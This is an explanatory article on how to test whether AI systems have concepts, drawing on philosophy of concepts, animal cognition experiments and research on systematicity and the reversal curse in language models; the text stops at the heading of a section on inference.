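# Evaluating whether AI systems possess concepts through tests of their abilities

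## What it is to have a concept

A concept is a component of thoughts. Someone who thinks that a dog is barking uses a concept of dogs and a concept of barking, and can use either one in other thoughts. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what an adult, an infant or another animal must be able to do to have a concept. The same question now arises for AI systems, some of which discuss debts, robins and colours as fluently as most people do. Researchers mostly approach it by testing what a system can do on scored tasks. What a good score shows depends on what it is to have a concept and on how the system got the score.

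Harvester ants carry their dead out of the nest to a refuse pile. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, asked whether these ants have a concept of death. The ants pass an obvious test by removing corpses and leaving living nestmates alone, but they find the corpses by smell. The biologist E. O. Wilson, whom Allen and Hauser quote, reported that workers treat almost any object daubed with oleic acid, a fatty acid found in decaying insects, as a corpse, including living nestmates. Allen and Hauser concluded that the ants recognise dead ants, but not *as* dead. In an ant's normal surroundings, the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ants, so the ants can identify corpses by smell without any concept of death.

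Some details need correcting. In the original experiments, Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, put pure oleic acid on paper squares, which the ants hauled away like corpses, but treated live ants with an acetone extract of whole corpses. On three occasions nestmates carried such ants to the refuse pile, and for an hour or two the treated ants kept walking back to the nest and being carried out again. Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, tried to repeat the result with pure oleic acid on live workers. Nestmates carried out 2 of the 15 workers she had chilled first and none of the 9 she had not chilled. Ants took her treated papers to the refuse pile 45% of the time and into the nest, as if they were food, 49% of the time, depending on what most of the visible ants were doing. In another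 species, the Argentine ant, Choe, Millar and Rust (2009), in *Chemical signals associated with life inhibit necrophoresis in Argentine ants*, found that workers remove a body once two compounds present on living ants have faded from it, which takes less than an hour. Workers threw out 18 of 20 live pupae coated with an extract of ants that had been dead for an hour, but only 2 of 20 coated with an extract of freshly killed ants.

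Allen and Hauser's point still holds, because those pupae were alive too, and altering the chemistry can therefore make ants discard living members of the colony. But which cue explains a successful performance is an empirical question, and the textbook claim that these ants rely on a single cue was at best incomplete.

### Concepts, cues and words

A reaction to a cue can look like a sophisticated ability. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic and read German, answering questions by tapping his hoof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* reports that the psychologist Otto Pfungst found the horse was following small movements his owner made without knowing it. People can rely on cues too. Allen and Hauser imagine someone who has learned to pick distributors (the part that sends current to the spark plugs) out of a heap of engine parts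 by their shape. She sorts well but doesn't know what a distributor is. Once she learns what distributors do, she can accept an oddly shaped one and reject a dummy of the right shape.

A concept also differs from the word for it. The word "bank" goes with two unrelated concepts, and people seem to have concepts they have no word for, as the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, argues that a person can also have a word without the concept. His example is a woman who chats happily about tomtits but only ever mentions their black heads and yellow breasts, and who believes that they are mammals. Bulov denies that she has the concept, since she cannot classify tomtits properly. This is open to dispute, because many philosophers hold that what a concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the thinker. On their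 view, a man who believes arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept of arthritis and a false belief about it, and the woman might likewise have the concept of a tomtit and be badly wrong about tomtits. A speaker who could only place the word in plausible sentences would be a clearer case of having a word without the concept.

In the thought that this loan is risky, one part picks out a particular loan and another ascribes to it the property of being risky. A person who can think this can normally also think that this loan is cheap, or that the bridge is risky. Gareth Evans made this kind of recombination a condition on having concepts, the Generality Constraint. As long as high interest rates and high risk go together, a clerk who flags every application with a rate above 20% flags the same applications as a colleague who considers whether the borrower will repay. Their decisions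 first differ when a firm that is about to fail applies for a low-interest loan, which only the colleague flags.

### Representations, abilities and senses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* compares philosophers' three main accounts of what concepts are.

The most widely held view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, physical items in the brain that stand for things as words do. Locke and Hume took them to be mental images. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known modern defender, took them to be symbols in a "language of thought" with its own grammar. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis also hold a version of the view. It explains how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts, since a limited stock of symbols allows endless combinations. Daniel Dennett objected that thinkers can have beliefs with no matching symbol inside. He observed that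 it may make sense to say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even when its programmers know that nothing in the program represents that rule.

On the abilities view, held by Michael Dummett, Anthony Kenny and others, to have the concept of a cat is to be able to do certain things, such as tell cats from other animals and draw some inferences about them. Dummett distrusted explanations that appeal to inner symbols because, if understanding a word meant translating it into a mental symbol, we would still have to explain what it is to understand the symbol. Supporters of the view differ widely over which abilities count. Castellano (2018) reports in *Concepts* that some require only the ability to sort objects or to identify the same substance again, while others, such as Robert Brandom and John McDowell, require a thinker to give and ask for reasons in language. Opponents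 object that the abilities view explains little about how thoughts combine or about the mental processes that make the abilities possible.

Christopher Peacocke and Edward Zalta identify concepts with senses, abstract objects of the kind that Gottlob Frege introduced. A sense is a way of thinking of something. The names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man, but they express different senses, because a reader can learn something from "Orwell was Blair" but not from "Orwell was Orwell". Because senses are abstract, there can be concepts that nobody will ever acquire, which Peacocke considers an advantage of the theory. But it is difficult to explain how a mind in the physical world can have access to an abstract object. Defenders of the theory say that thinkers "grasp" senses, and critics reply that this is a metaphor.

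The three answers are partly compatible. For instance, a philosopher may hold that concepts are mental representations and that two representations count as the same concept when they express the same sense.

### What abilities are and what they show

The constitutive claim is that having a concept *consists in* having certain abilities, and nothing else about the thinker matters. It is easy to confuse with the evidential claim, which is that abilities are a reason to believe a thinker has the concept, whatever having it consists in.

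In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn rejects the constitutive claim by analogy. Having legs does not consist in being able to walk, because paralysed people have legs. Similarly, he argues, someone with a splitting headache or damage to the parts of the brain used for thinking may keep a concept but lose the ability to use it. McGinn takes a concept to be a mental representation, and the ability to think with it to be a typical consequence of having it. His view is compatible with the evidential claim, just as walking across a room is excellent evidence of having legs. Castellano's view is also compatible with it. He identifies concepts with rules for sorting and inferring, not with abilities, but holds that anyone who possesses a concept has cognitive abilities that go with it.

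The choice between the claims does affect how much remains to be shown after a test. Bulov, who defends a version of the constitutive claim, illustrates this with an experiment by Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke. They showed infants of about three months a moving bar with its middle hidden. When the cover came off, the infants looked longer at two short bars moving together than at a single solid one, which suggests that they had taken the visible ends for parts of one object. Psychologists commonly conclude that the infants have a *representation* of some kind. Bulov replies that the experiment shows the ability, and that inferring a representation takes a further step, which he, as an abilities theorist, doesn't need to take. He is right that the step is a further one. But an abilities theorist also has to get from success on a task to the ability that the task is meant to measure,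 and the ants succeed without having that ability.

A tester who relies only on the evidential claim has to allow that a thinker may have the concept but fail the test for unrelated reasons, as in McGinn's cases, or may lack the concept but pass by following a cue. But the tester does not need to settle what concepts are before starting.

### Criteria for animals

Researchers studying animal behaviour faced these problems decades ago, with subjects that could not explain what they were doing. In the 1970s Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a tree. The birds responded correctly to distant trees, parts of trees, and decoys such as a stick of celery or a vine on a wall. Many readers took this to show that pigeons have the concept of a tree. Allen and Hauser thought it showed only that pigeons can sort things, like the mechanic they imagined.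 They wanted evidence of a representation that does not depend solely on perceptual information, and proposed testing for two abilities. An animal with a concept should be able to draw on several kinds of perceptual input and use what it learns in a range of situations. It should also be able to change what it counts as evidence that the concept applies.

Allen and Hauser proposed two thought experiments to test whether an animal has a concept of death. In one, researchers use a hidden loudspeaker to play a vervet monkey the recorded distress call of her dead infant. If she looks towards the speaker as she did when the infant was alive, this is not evidence of a concept of death. If she starts searching, she may believe that the infant is only missing. If she ignores the call, she may have registered that the infant is gone for good, although Allen and Hauser admit that she may not have heard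 it. The other experiment uses a drug that makes an animal appear dead for a while. Its companions see it revive, then later see it drugged again, and finally see a different animal drugged. A person would be unlikely to be fooled twice. If the companions come to trust the signs of death less in both animals, but still respond normally when they have additional evidence of a real death, they are distinguishing death from its signs. Both experiments face obvious practical and ethical obstacles, and Allen and Hauser reported no results. The philosopher Susana Monsó has since argued that a concept of death is relatively easy to acquire and probably common in nature.

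Allen and Hauser set aside concepts such as red, which they thought closer to perception. Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, made that kind of concept their starting point. For an animal to have the concept of red, Newen and Bartels require that

- it represents red in a stable way across a range of different objects;
- it can represent other properties of the same object as well, such as its shape;
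- it can pick out the redness without the redness having to force itself on the animal's attention;
- it places red in a minimal network of related concepts, as one colour among others and not, say, as a danger signal.

Their chief example is Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained to answer spoken questions. Shown a single green object, Alex could name either its colour or its shape, depending on which she asked for. He saw the same object both times, so the sight of it alone cannot explain why his answers differed. A bird that had only learned to say "green" when it saw green would fail when asked for the shape. Alex's answers are better evidence of a concept than any amount of pecking at green things, because they bear on several of the conditions together.

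The two proposals differ on what the tests are for. Allen and Hauser treat behaviour as evidence of an inner representation and decline to give necessary or sufficient conditions for having a concept. Newen and Bartels also call concepts mental representations, but in their theory an animal's capacities give its representations their content, which is close to the constitutive claim.

### Fodor's objection and the replies

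Fodor rejected the abilities view because he thought that sorting and inferring presuppose a concept and so cannot explain what it is to have it. Suppose that having the concept of a dog consists in being able to sort dogs from other things. Ants sort dead nestmates from living ones, and few people would accept that as enough for having a concept, so the abilities theorist must mean sorting dogs *as dogs*, which is putting an animal in the pile because one takes it to be a dog. But taking something to be a dog already requires having the concept. Inference raises the same problem, because nobody can reason from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal" without being able to think that Rex is a dog.

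He added a case in which sorting cannot even distinguish two concepts. A closed figure with straight sides is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. Such a figure necessarily has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so a perfect sorter of triangular figures and a perfect sorter of trilateral ones would always make the same piles. Yet the concepts differ, since a child can discover that triangular figures are trilateral, whereas it is trivial that triangular figures are triangular.

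An abilities theorist can respond to the triangle case by considering other abilities besides sorting. Someone who thinks of a figure as triangular is ready to reason about its angles, while someone who thinks of it as trilateral is ready to reason about its sides. They will also tend to make different mistakes when the figures are hard to see. For example, a smudge over the corners of a drawing will hinder the person who counts angles. Fodor could answer that these abilities involve the concepts of an angle and a side, so the theorist must still explain what it is to have those concepts. He could also ask which of the many possible inferences belong to the concept, a persistent problem for theories that define concepts by their inferences.

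The charge of circularity is most damaging to theorists who hope to build concepts out of abilities that involve no concepts. It is much less damaging to those who say that having a concept consists in having a group of related abilities, some of which cannot be described without mentioning the concept. Fodor's own account is open to much the same charge. He wrote that to have the concept of a table is "to be able to think about tables as such", and McGinn points out that this too identifies having a concept with having an ability. McGinn means this as a criticism, since he thinks both sides are wrong. But if he has read Fodor correctly, the disagreement between Fodor and the abilities theorists is about *which* ability matters.

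Bulov gives the most detailed recent version of the abilities view. He does not discuss the circularity objection, but his account suggests an answer to it. A concept, for Bulov, is a managing ability together with the subordinate abilities that it coordinates. In the case of dogs the subordinate abilities are to

1. distinguish dogs from other objects,
2. use the word "dog",
3. compare and combine an image of a dog with other images,
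4. combine the word with other words,
5. find relations between the concept of a dog and other concepts, such as that of a puppy.

A person might have the concept with only the first, third and fifth of these abilities, provided she can coordinate them. On this view, the ability to distinguish dogs could be as simple as the ants' ability to detect corpses, and it would become part of a concept through its connection with the other abilities.

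Bulov argues for the managing ability from how quickly people switch tasks. People categorise a word faster and more accurately just after seeing a picture of the same thing, or of something of the same kind, and he infers that something ties together the abilities belonging to one concept. He adds that this could not be a shared image, because pyrite looks much like gold and people still keep the two concepts apart. The evidence only weakly supports a managing ability, because a stored symbol for dogs, linked to everything a person knows about them, would predict the same speeds, and so would direct links between the abilities with nothing to manage them. The fifth item on his list also mentions the concept of a dog, so Fodor's circle remains, though it is smaller. Bulov does make it plausible that a concept involves some organisation among abilities, and that a tester should check whether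 they work together as well as whether each is present.

Fodor's objection is compatible with the evidential claim and in one respect strengthens it. If nobody can sort dogs as dogs without the concept, then any creature that does sort them as dogs has the concept. But it is hard to find out whether a creature sorts them as dogs or by some property that happens to go with being a dog, and the triangle case shows that even a perfect record of sorting may not settle this.

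### Language models as subjects

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method, and each question or task is called a benchmark item.

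Bulov follows Peter van Inwagen in reserving the word "ability" for agents. A computer that performs a thousand calculations a second has only a capacity in their sense. AI researchers use "ability" or "capability" more loosely, for anything a system would reliably succeed at under stated conditions. They can therefore test a model's abilities without first deciding whether it is an agent.

Researchers can study ants only through their behaviour, but they usually have to judge a language model by its words, so the worry about Bulov's tomtit enthusiast applies directly to models. Experiments are also far easier to run on models. A researcher can change one detail of a question and ask it again a thousand times, whereas Allen and Hauser would have needed to drug a second monkey to repeat their experiment. A researcher with access to the network can also record all of its activations, the numbers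 it computes while it processes an input. No record of a monkey's brain is that complete, but nobody can yet reliably tell what the activations represent.

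## Thinking of an object and ascribing a property to it

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans gave the standard account of what goes into a simple thought. On his account, someone who thinks that a loan is risky uses two abilities. One is the ability to think of that loan, which she also uses in every other thought about it. The other is the ability to think of something as risky, which she also uses whenever she thinks that something else is risky. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, quote Evans's description of the thought that *a* is F as lying "at the intersection of two series ...", one of thoughts about *a* and the other of thoughts that something is F.

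The Generality Constraint requires that a thinker who can use the two abilities separately can also use them in any pairing. Suppose she can think of *n* objects, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and of things as having *m* properties, F₁ to Fₘ. She must then be able to think that *a*ᵢ is Fⱼ for every *i* and *j*, so her *n* + *m* abilities give her *n* × *m* thoughts. With a thousand objects and a thousand properties, 2,000 abilities are enough for a million thoughts, which she would otherwise have to acquire one at a time.

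Evans wrote as if a thinker recombined objects and properties, but Clapp and Duhau point out that he must have meant concepts of them. The difference matters for a reader who hasn't learned that George Orwell was Eric Blair. She has two concepts of one man and should be able to combine each with every concept of a property she has. Clapp and Duhau also note that the constraint doesn't include Evans's own view that concepts are abilities, so someone who takes concepts to be symbols in the brain can accept the constraint too.

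The constraint rules out some things that look like concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that hearing it need not involve any representation they can use in deliberate thought. A child who never confuses "rake" with "lake" may be unable to think that "r" is harder to make than "l".

### A grid of sixteen thoughts

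Four objects and four properties can be paired in sixteen ways. To test whether a model can recombine them, a researcher could train it on texts that discuss twelve of these pairs and omit the other four.

| | cheap | old | risky | unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the loan** | held out | trained | trained | trained |
| **the bridge** | trained | held out | trained | trained |
| **the ladder** | trained | trained | held out | trained |
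| **the mushroom** | trained | trained | trained | held out |

Every object and every property occurs in three trained combinations, so the model has had a chance to acquire all eight abilities. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, defines the "compositional closure" of a training set as everything that one can build from its parts and rules. The closure of these twelve combinations is all sixteen. A model generalises compositionally if getting the training set right ensures that it gets the closure right. If the researcher had held out the whole "risky" column, a failure there would show only that nobody had taught the model about risk.

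Each test question includes a short description. For example, the model reads about a ladder with a cracked rung and has to judge whether the ladder is risky. If it does well on the twelve trained combinations and badly on the four held-out ones, it has probably learned the combinations one at a time. If it fails across the whole mushroom row, including the trained combinations, it probably has no adequate way of thinking of the mushroom, but its results for the loan, the bridge and the ladder are still valid. Similarly, if it fails down a whole column, the problem is probably with how it thinks of that property.

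A single failed cell is harder to interpret. On a strict reading of the constraint, a thinker who cannot think that the mushroom is unusual either lacks the concept of being unusual or has no genuine thoughts about the mushroom. But a wrong answer doesn't establish that the model cannot think this. The question may have been ambiguous, or the model may have been trained on so many texts describing mushrooms as common that it repeats this regardless of the description it is given. The researcher should reword the question and change the description before concluding anything. If the answers then vary between attempts, the model's ability is at best unreliable.

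Success also needs checking. If all four objects in the test descriptions are risky, a model can pass the whole column by answering yes whenever the word "risky" appears, regardless of the object. So each row and each column needs some cases where the right answer is no. The researcher also needs enough questions to make passing by guesswork unlikely. A model that guesses gets all four held-out cells right one time in sixteen if each cell has one yes-or-no question, but only about once in a million if each has five.

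Evans's official constraint requires a thinker to fill the whole grid, but he conceded that this may be an ideal that human thought only approximates. *The generality of particular thought* (2010) raises objections to two arguments for his strong version and defends a weaker one. Clapp and Duhau show that the constraint can also be weakened too far. Anyone who states it has to settle what kind of ability it requires, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many of the recombined thoughts the thinker must be able to entertain. Strict answers to all three produce a condition that ordinary people probably fail, while lax answers produce one that excludes almost nothing. A score of fifteen out of sixteen is therefore good evidence of recombination on a moderate version of the constraint, but it is a failure on Evans's official version if the one miss reflects a real gap in ability.

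### Odd combinations

All sixteen combinations make sense, but this isn't true of every grid. An unrestricted constraint would require that someone who can think that two is a prime number and that Caesar is a Roman can also think that Caesar is a prime number. Evans did not want to require this, so he added a proviso about "the categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects". Clapp and Duhau connect this proviso with Gilbert Ryle's notion of a category mistake, the error of ascribing to a thing the wrong kind of property.

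There is a good case for dropping the proviso. "Caesar is a prime number" has consequences anyone can work out, such as that some Roman was a number and that Caesar is not divisible by four. People use such consequences to interpret metaphors like "Life's but a walking shadow", which breaks the categories just as badly. The Caesar sentence also seems plainly false, because Caesar was not a number. Defenders of the proviso can reply that it is possible to work out what follows from a string of words even when the string expresses no thought.

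The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* sorts explanations of what is wrong with category mistakes into syntactic, semantic and pragmatic ones. On a typical pragmatic explanation, the sentence expresses a thought, but nobody would have reason to assert it. On some semantic explanations, the sentence expresses no thought, so there is no thought that a thinker could fail to have.

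The safer test combinations are sensible ones that probably nobody has written down, such as the thought that the ladder in the town hall is older than the mayor. Odd combinations such as "Caesar is a prime number" are also rare in print, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they confuse whether the model has the concepts with whether the combination is meaningful. Evans would have allowed a model to reject that sentence as nonsense. A tester who uses odd combinations should therefore accept both "false" and "meaningless", as long as the model can explain its answer.

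### Recombining without a prompt

A thinker may be able to form a recombined thought only when something it perceives prompts it. Camp (2009), in *Putting Thoughts to Work*, distinguished this weak way of satisfying the constraint from a stronger one. Suppose a dog has seen a ball under the sofa and a bone in the garden. If the bone were under the sofa and the dog looked there, it would register that the bone was there. The dog therefore satisfies the constraint in the weak sense, because the right stimulus would produce each recombined representation. But it might still be unable to wonder, while lying in the kitchen, whether the bone is under the sofa, or to go and check. To satisfy the constraint in the stronger sense, which Camp held that conceptual thought requires, the dog must be able to combine the parts more or less independently of what it currently perceives.

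Quilty-Dunn denies that having concepts requires stimulus-independence. Like McGinn, Quilty-Dunn takes concepts to be representations that a thinker could in principle have without any particular mental ability. On this view, the dog might have a concept of the bone that it never uses unprompted, so failing Camp's stronger test would be poor evidence that it lacks the concept.

Applying the distinction to language models takes care, because everything a model writes is a response to some input. But a tester can control how much of the thought the input supplies. The question "Is the ladder risky?" already combines the ladder with the property of being risky. If the tester instead describes the contents of a garage, including a ladder with a cracked rung, and asks what the owner should deal with before lending the garage to a neighbour, the model has to connect the ladder with risk itself.

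### The systematicity argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made recombination central to an argument against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They took it as plain that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that anyone who grasps why "A and B" implies "A" for some sentences A and B can do so for others. They called this feature of thought systematicity.

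Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, trace how the argument continues. A symbol system explains systematicity if its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts and its operations respond to how those parts are arranged. A system that builds "John loves Mary" out of three symbols can also build "Mary loves John". In a neural network, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, the only basic relation between the items that carry meaning is that one activates another. A network could therefore be wired to represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Any systematicity it had would then be an accident, but people are not systematic by accident. They allowed that a network might *implement* a symbol system, as silicon does in a computer, but then the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would interest only neurologists.

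Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and Evans's Generality Constraint concern much the same pattern. For Evans, the pattern is part of what it is to have thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated it as an observation that a theory of the mind has to explain, and observations can turn out to be only roughly true. Another weakness of their argument is that a symbol system can also be unsystematic. For example, a programmer could store "John loves Mary" as a single symbol with no parts. To explain systematicity, defenders of symbols must add that the mind uses small, reusable ones, and defenders of networks may be able to add something similar about how networks learn. According to Woydt and colleagues, a training method that *reliably* produced systematic networks would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a single systematic network would not, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that one could exist.

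The success of language models has changed the debate but not settled it. As recently as 2010, Samuels wrote that there were "no remotely plausible connectionist accounts of human reasoning". Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, quotes this as a dismissal that is no longer possible. But Rothschild also thinks that symbols have been vindicated, because the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language, which is itself a system of symbols. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, reaches a related position from neuroscience. He argues that what we know about neurons rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought, which uses a digital code like a computer's, but allows for brain states that mirror some of the structure of natural language.

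### Tests of recombination in networks

The early tests favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were almost perfect on commands randomly held out of training. But they nearly always failed on "jump twice" when the training commands had included "jump" only by itself, even though those commands had included "twice" with other verbs.

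Five years later Lake and Baroni reported that a different training method, called meta-learning, had produced systematic generalisation at or above the human level. As Woydt and colleagues describe it, the method trains a network on a long series of small puzzles instead of on one language. Each puzzle has its own miniature language, with up to eight invented words that translate into sequences of six colours. Some words stand for a colour and others for an operation, so "fep" might mean that the preceding colour appears twice. The network sees a few translated examples and has to translate new strings. The words change meaning with each puzzle. After 100,000 puzzles, an ordinary transformer (the type of network that language models use) was good at working out an unfamiliar miniature language from its examples.

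Woydt and colleagues re-examined the trained network and disputed the result. They first compared the 200 puzzles Lake and Baroni had used for validation with the training puzzles. If one ignores which word plays which role, 179 of the 200 used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. This only weakens the claim that the validation puzzles were new, because the network still had to work out from the examples which word meant what.

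When the researchers ran each test question ten times, the network's success rates on its three worst puzzles were 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". Only one example contained "twice", and it also contained "three times", with six dots of one colour as the translation. A person who had worked out "three times" from the other examples could infer that the remaining word means "twice". In another puzzle, the network read most strings of a given form one way and a few another way, although the strings differed only in their colour words. These errors would appear in the grid as isolated failed cells, and changes of wording cannot explain them, since the wording has no other content. Woydt and colleagues distinguish such errors from systematic ones, in which a learner consistently applies a mistaken rule. They propose that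 a successful system must consistently avoid unsystematic errors.

That standard may be too strict for a mind, though it is reasonable for a calculator. People make slips too, and the three puzzles were the worst of the whole set. The test refutes the idea that this network had mastered recombination as a symbol system would, but it gives much weaker support to the title's wider claim that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity. The network was small and specialised, could handle at most ten input words, and had to answer in a single step with no chance to check a guess against the examples. Woydt and colleagues recommend training models to form a rule, test it and correct it, and they count training language models to reason before answering as a breakthrough in that direction. Current models work this way, so errors made in a single step are a poor guide to what they can do.

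Duneau found that a model's design can affect recombination even when it has little effect on other abilities. She compared neural networks with models built from quantum circuits on simple stories about people moving between places. Both assembled the meaning of a story from separate units for its words. Their scores were within 5% of each other on other aspects of compositionality, such as handling longer stories, but differed by at least 10% on the systematicity test. A good score on length or vocabulary therefore cannot replace a direct test with held-out combinations.

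### The reversal curse

Models can also fail to reverse a fact they have learned. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on "A is B" often could not produce "B is A", and called this the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) repeats the best-known example, in which a model may correctly answer that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The failure appeared in models regardless of their size.

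*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the slogan is slightly misleading, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, a robin is a bird, but a bird need not be a robin. A fair test pairs a relation with its inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of".

The likely cause is that standard models learn only to predict what comes next. A sentence that names Cruise before Pfeiffer trains the model to produce "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise", but not "Cruise" after "Pfeiffer".

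In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this explanation. Their largest data set linked 1,000 invented entities by 20 relations, and the models saw nearly all the facts in both directions. For 200 facts they saw only the forward direction. Models trained in the standard way scored close to zero on the reversed versions of those 200, despite thousands of examples showing that the relations could be reversed. Two other training methods, which hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in, raised the score to 100% and 99.5%. On more natural material, such as facts about which fictional celebrity directed a film, the scores were 86.4% and 45.0%. But when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to zero in every data set where they could run the comparison. So the models learned to answer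 in a given direction only if they had been trained to predict the kind of name that the answer required.

Two other studies suggest that the curse is less fundamental than it first seemed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a single-layer transformer can overcome the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which exposure to both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. It attributes the failures to the left-to-right order of training rather than a failure to understand what an inverse relation is.

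As of 2026, the reversal curse persists under standard training, but researchers can reduce or remove it by training models differently. These remedies may not give the model a single piece of knowledge that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and for its reverse and found them far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. The largest model in that study had four billion parameters, so it does not establish how often the largest current models fail on reversals.

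The reversal curse does not by itself show that a model violates the Generality Constraint. The constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, and a thinker can entertain a thought without believing it or being able to recall it. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that language models use information in the prompt much more flexibly than information absorbed in training. A model that cannot recall whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is may have no difficulty once the prompt states the fact in either order. People have a mild version of the problem, since they find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards. But the curse does undermine a common way of testing for concepts. If a model fails a question about Pfeiffer, the tester cannot conclude that it lacks a way of thinking of her, because it may be able to retrieve the fact only when asked about her son.

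### Identifying a thing from its description

The tests of recombination mostly assume that the model can think of the object. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested that ability more directly in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*PNAS*, 2025). They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model is given a description and must supply the word. For example, the answer to both "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" is "moon". The descriptions came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects, and before each question the model was given some examples of descriptions paired with words.

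Llama 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, gave exactly the right word or a listed synonym 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% of the time with 24. The researchers then tried to mislead it by including among the examples the description they were about to ask about, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When that was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it copied the label less often and gave the right word more often.

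This shows that the model does more than copy from the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model works out the object from the description, since dictionary definitions are common on the internet and its training data may have included many of these. To partly address this, Xu and colleagues had another model write three new descriptions of each object, which gave consistent results. They also shuffled the words of the descriptions, and this changed the model's predictions, so it was not relying on word choice alone.

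To compare Llama with people, the researchers used other tasks. They took the activations at the point where Llama was about to name an object and tested whether these predicted human judgments. For each set of three objects, they found the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. These choices matched those of individual people 52.4% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the agreement among people sets a ceiling of about 67.7%. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. The activations for different objects also formed groups, and assigning each object to the nearest group gave the category that people had chosen in 90.6% of cases. The activations also predicted part of the brain responses of three people who looked at pictures of the objects in a scanner, especially in the higher visual areas.

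One of the comparisons comes close to a grid of objects and properties. It uses human ratings of the members of nine categories on features such as size, speed and danger, with 52 pairings of a category and a feature. To rank animals by size, Xu and colleagues took the difference between the activations for a whale and for an ant, then measured where the other animals fell along that line. Orders produced this way correlated strongly with the human ratings for 48 of the 52 pairings. The median correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest was for the age of items of clothing. So the activations for a cheetah contain information about both its speed and its size, and a researcher can extract the two separately, as one would expect if the model could think of a cheetah as fast and also as medium-sized. But the researchers, not the model, extracted this information,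 and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

### Sentences and thoughts

A program with four nouns, four adjectives and a rule for joining them can print all sixteen sentences of the grid without having any of the thoughts they express. English grammar lets almost any noun go with almost any adjective, so a fluent system will produce recombined sentences whether or not anything else in it recombines. To infer the thought from the sentence, a tester needs a further premise about what the system can do with the sentence.

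How demanding that premise should be depends on what it takes to entertain a thought. Clapp and Duhau suggest that a thinker might need only to recognise that the sentence can be true or false, or might need to be able to check whether it is true. Evans required her to know what it would be for it to be true. The program meets none of these requirements, and a tester can test a language model for each of them. For "the ladder is unusual", the tester might describe four ladders and ask which of them would make the sentence true, or ask what a carpenter would find surprising in a shed where one ladder has its rungs on the outside. The second question is harder to pass by association because it leaves out the word "unusual".

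Rothschild gives an informal example of the harder kind. In August 2024 he asked a version of GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. The model answered that the table would tilt towards the short leg and gravity would move the roll to the lower side. Hardly anyone is likely to have written about that arrangement before, and the question did not mention tilting. Rothschild uses the example to illustrate a skill that others have tested more thoroughly, and one success would prove little. But it shows that testers should look for a recombined thought that the model forms itself and then uses.

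Rothschild's wider argument also suggests that the gap between sentence and thought is smaller in a language model than in a person. He holds that natural language is useful for reasoning because it is so compressed, and that language models reason well because they work in it. If so, a model's sentences may be part of its reasoning and not just a report of it. A model that writes out its steps can base its next step on "the table tilts towards the short leg". A tester can check whether it does by changing the sentence to say that the table is level and letting the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using the sentence. If not, the model wasn't using it, though it may have worked out the tilt elsewhere in the network, where the tester cannot read it.

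## Drawing the inferences that a concept supports

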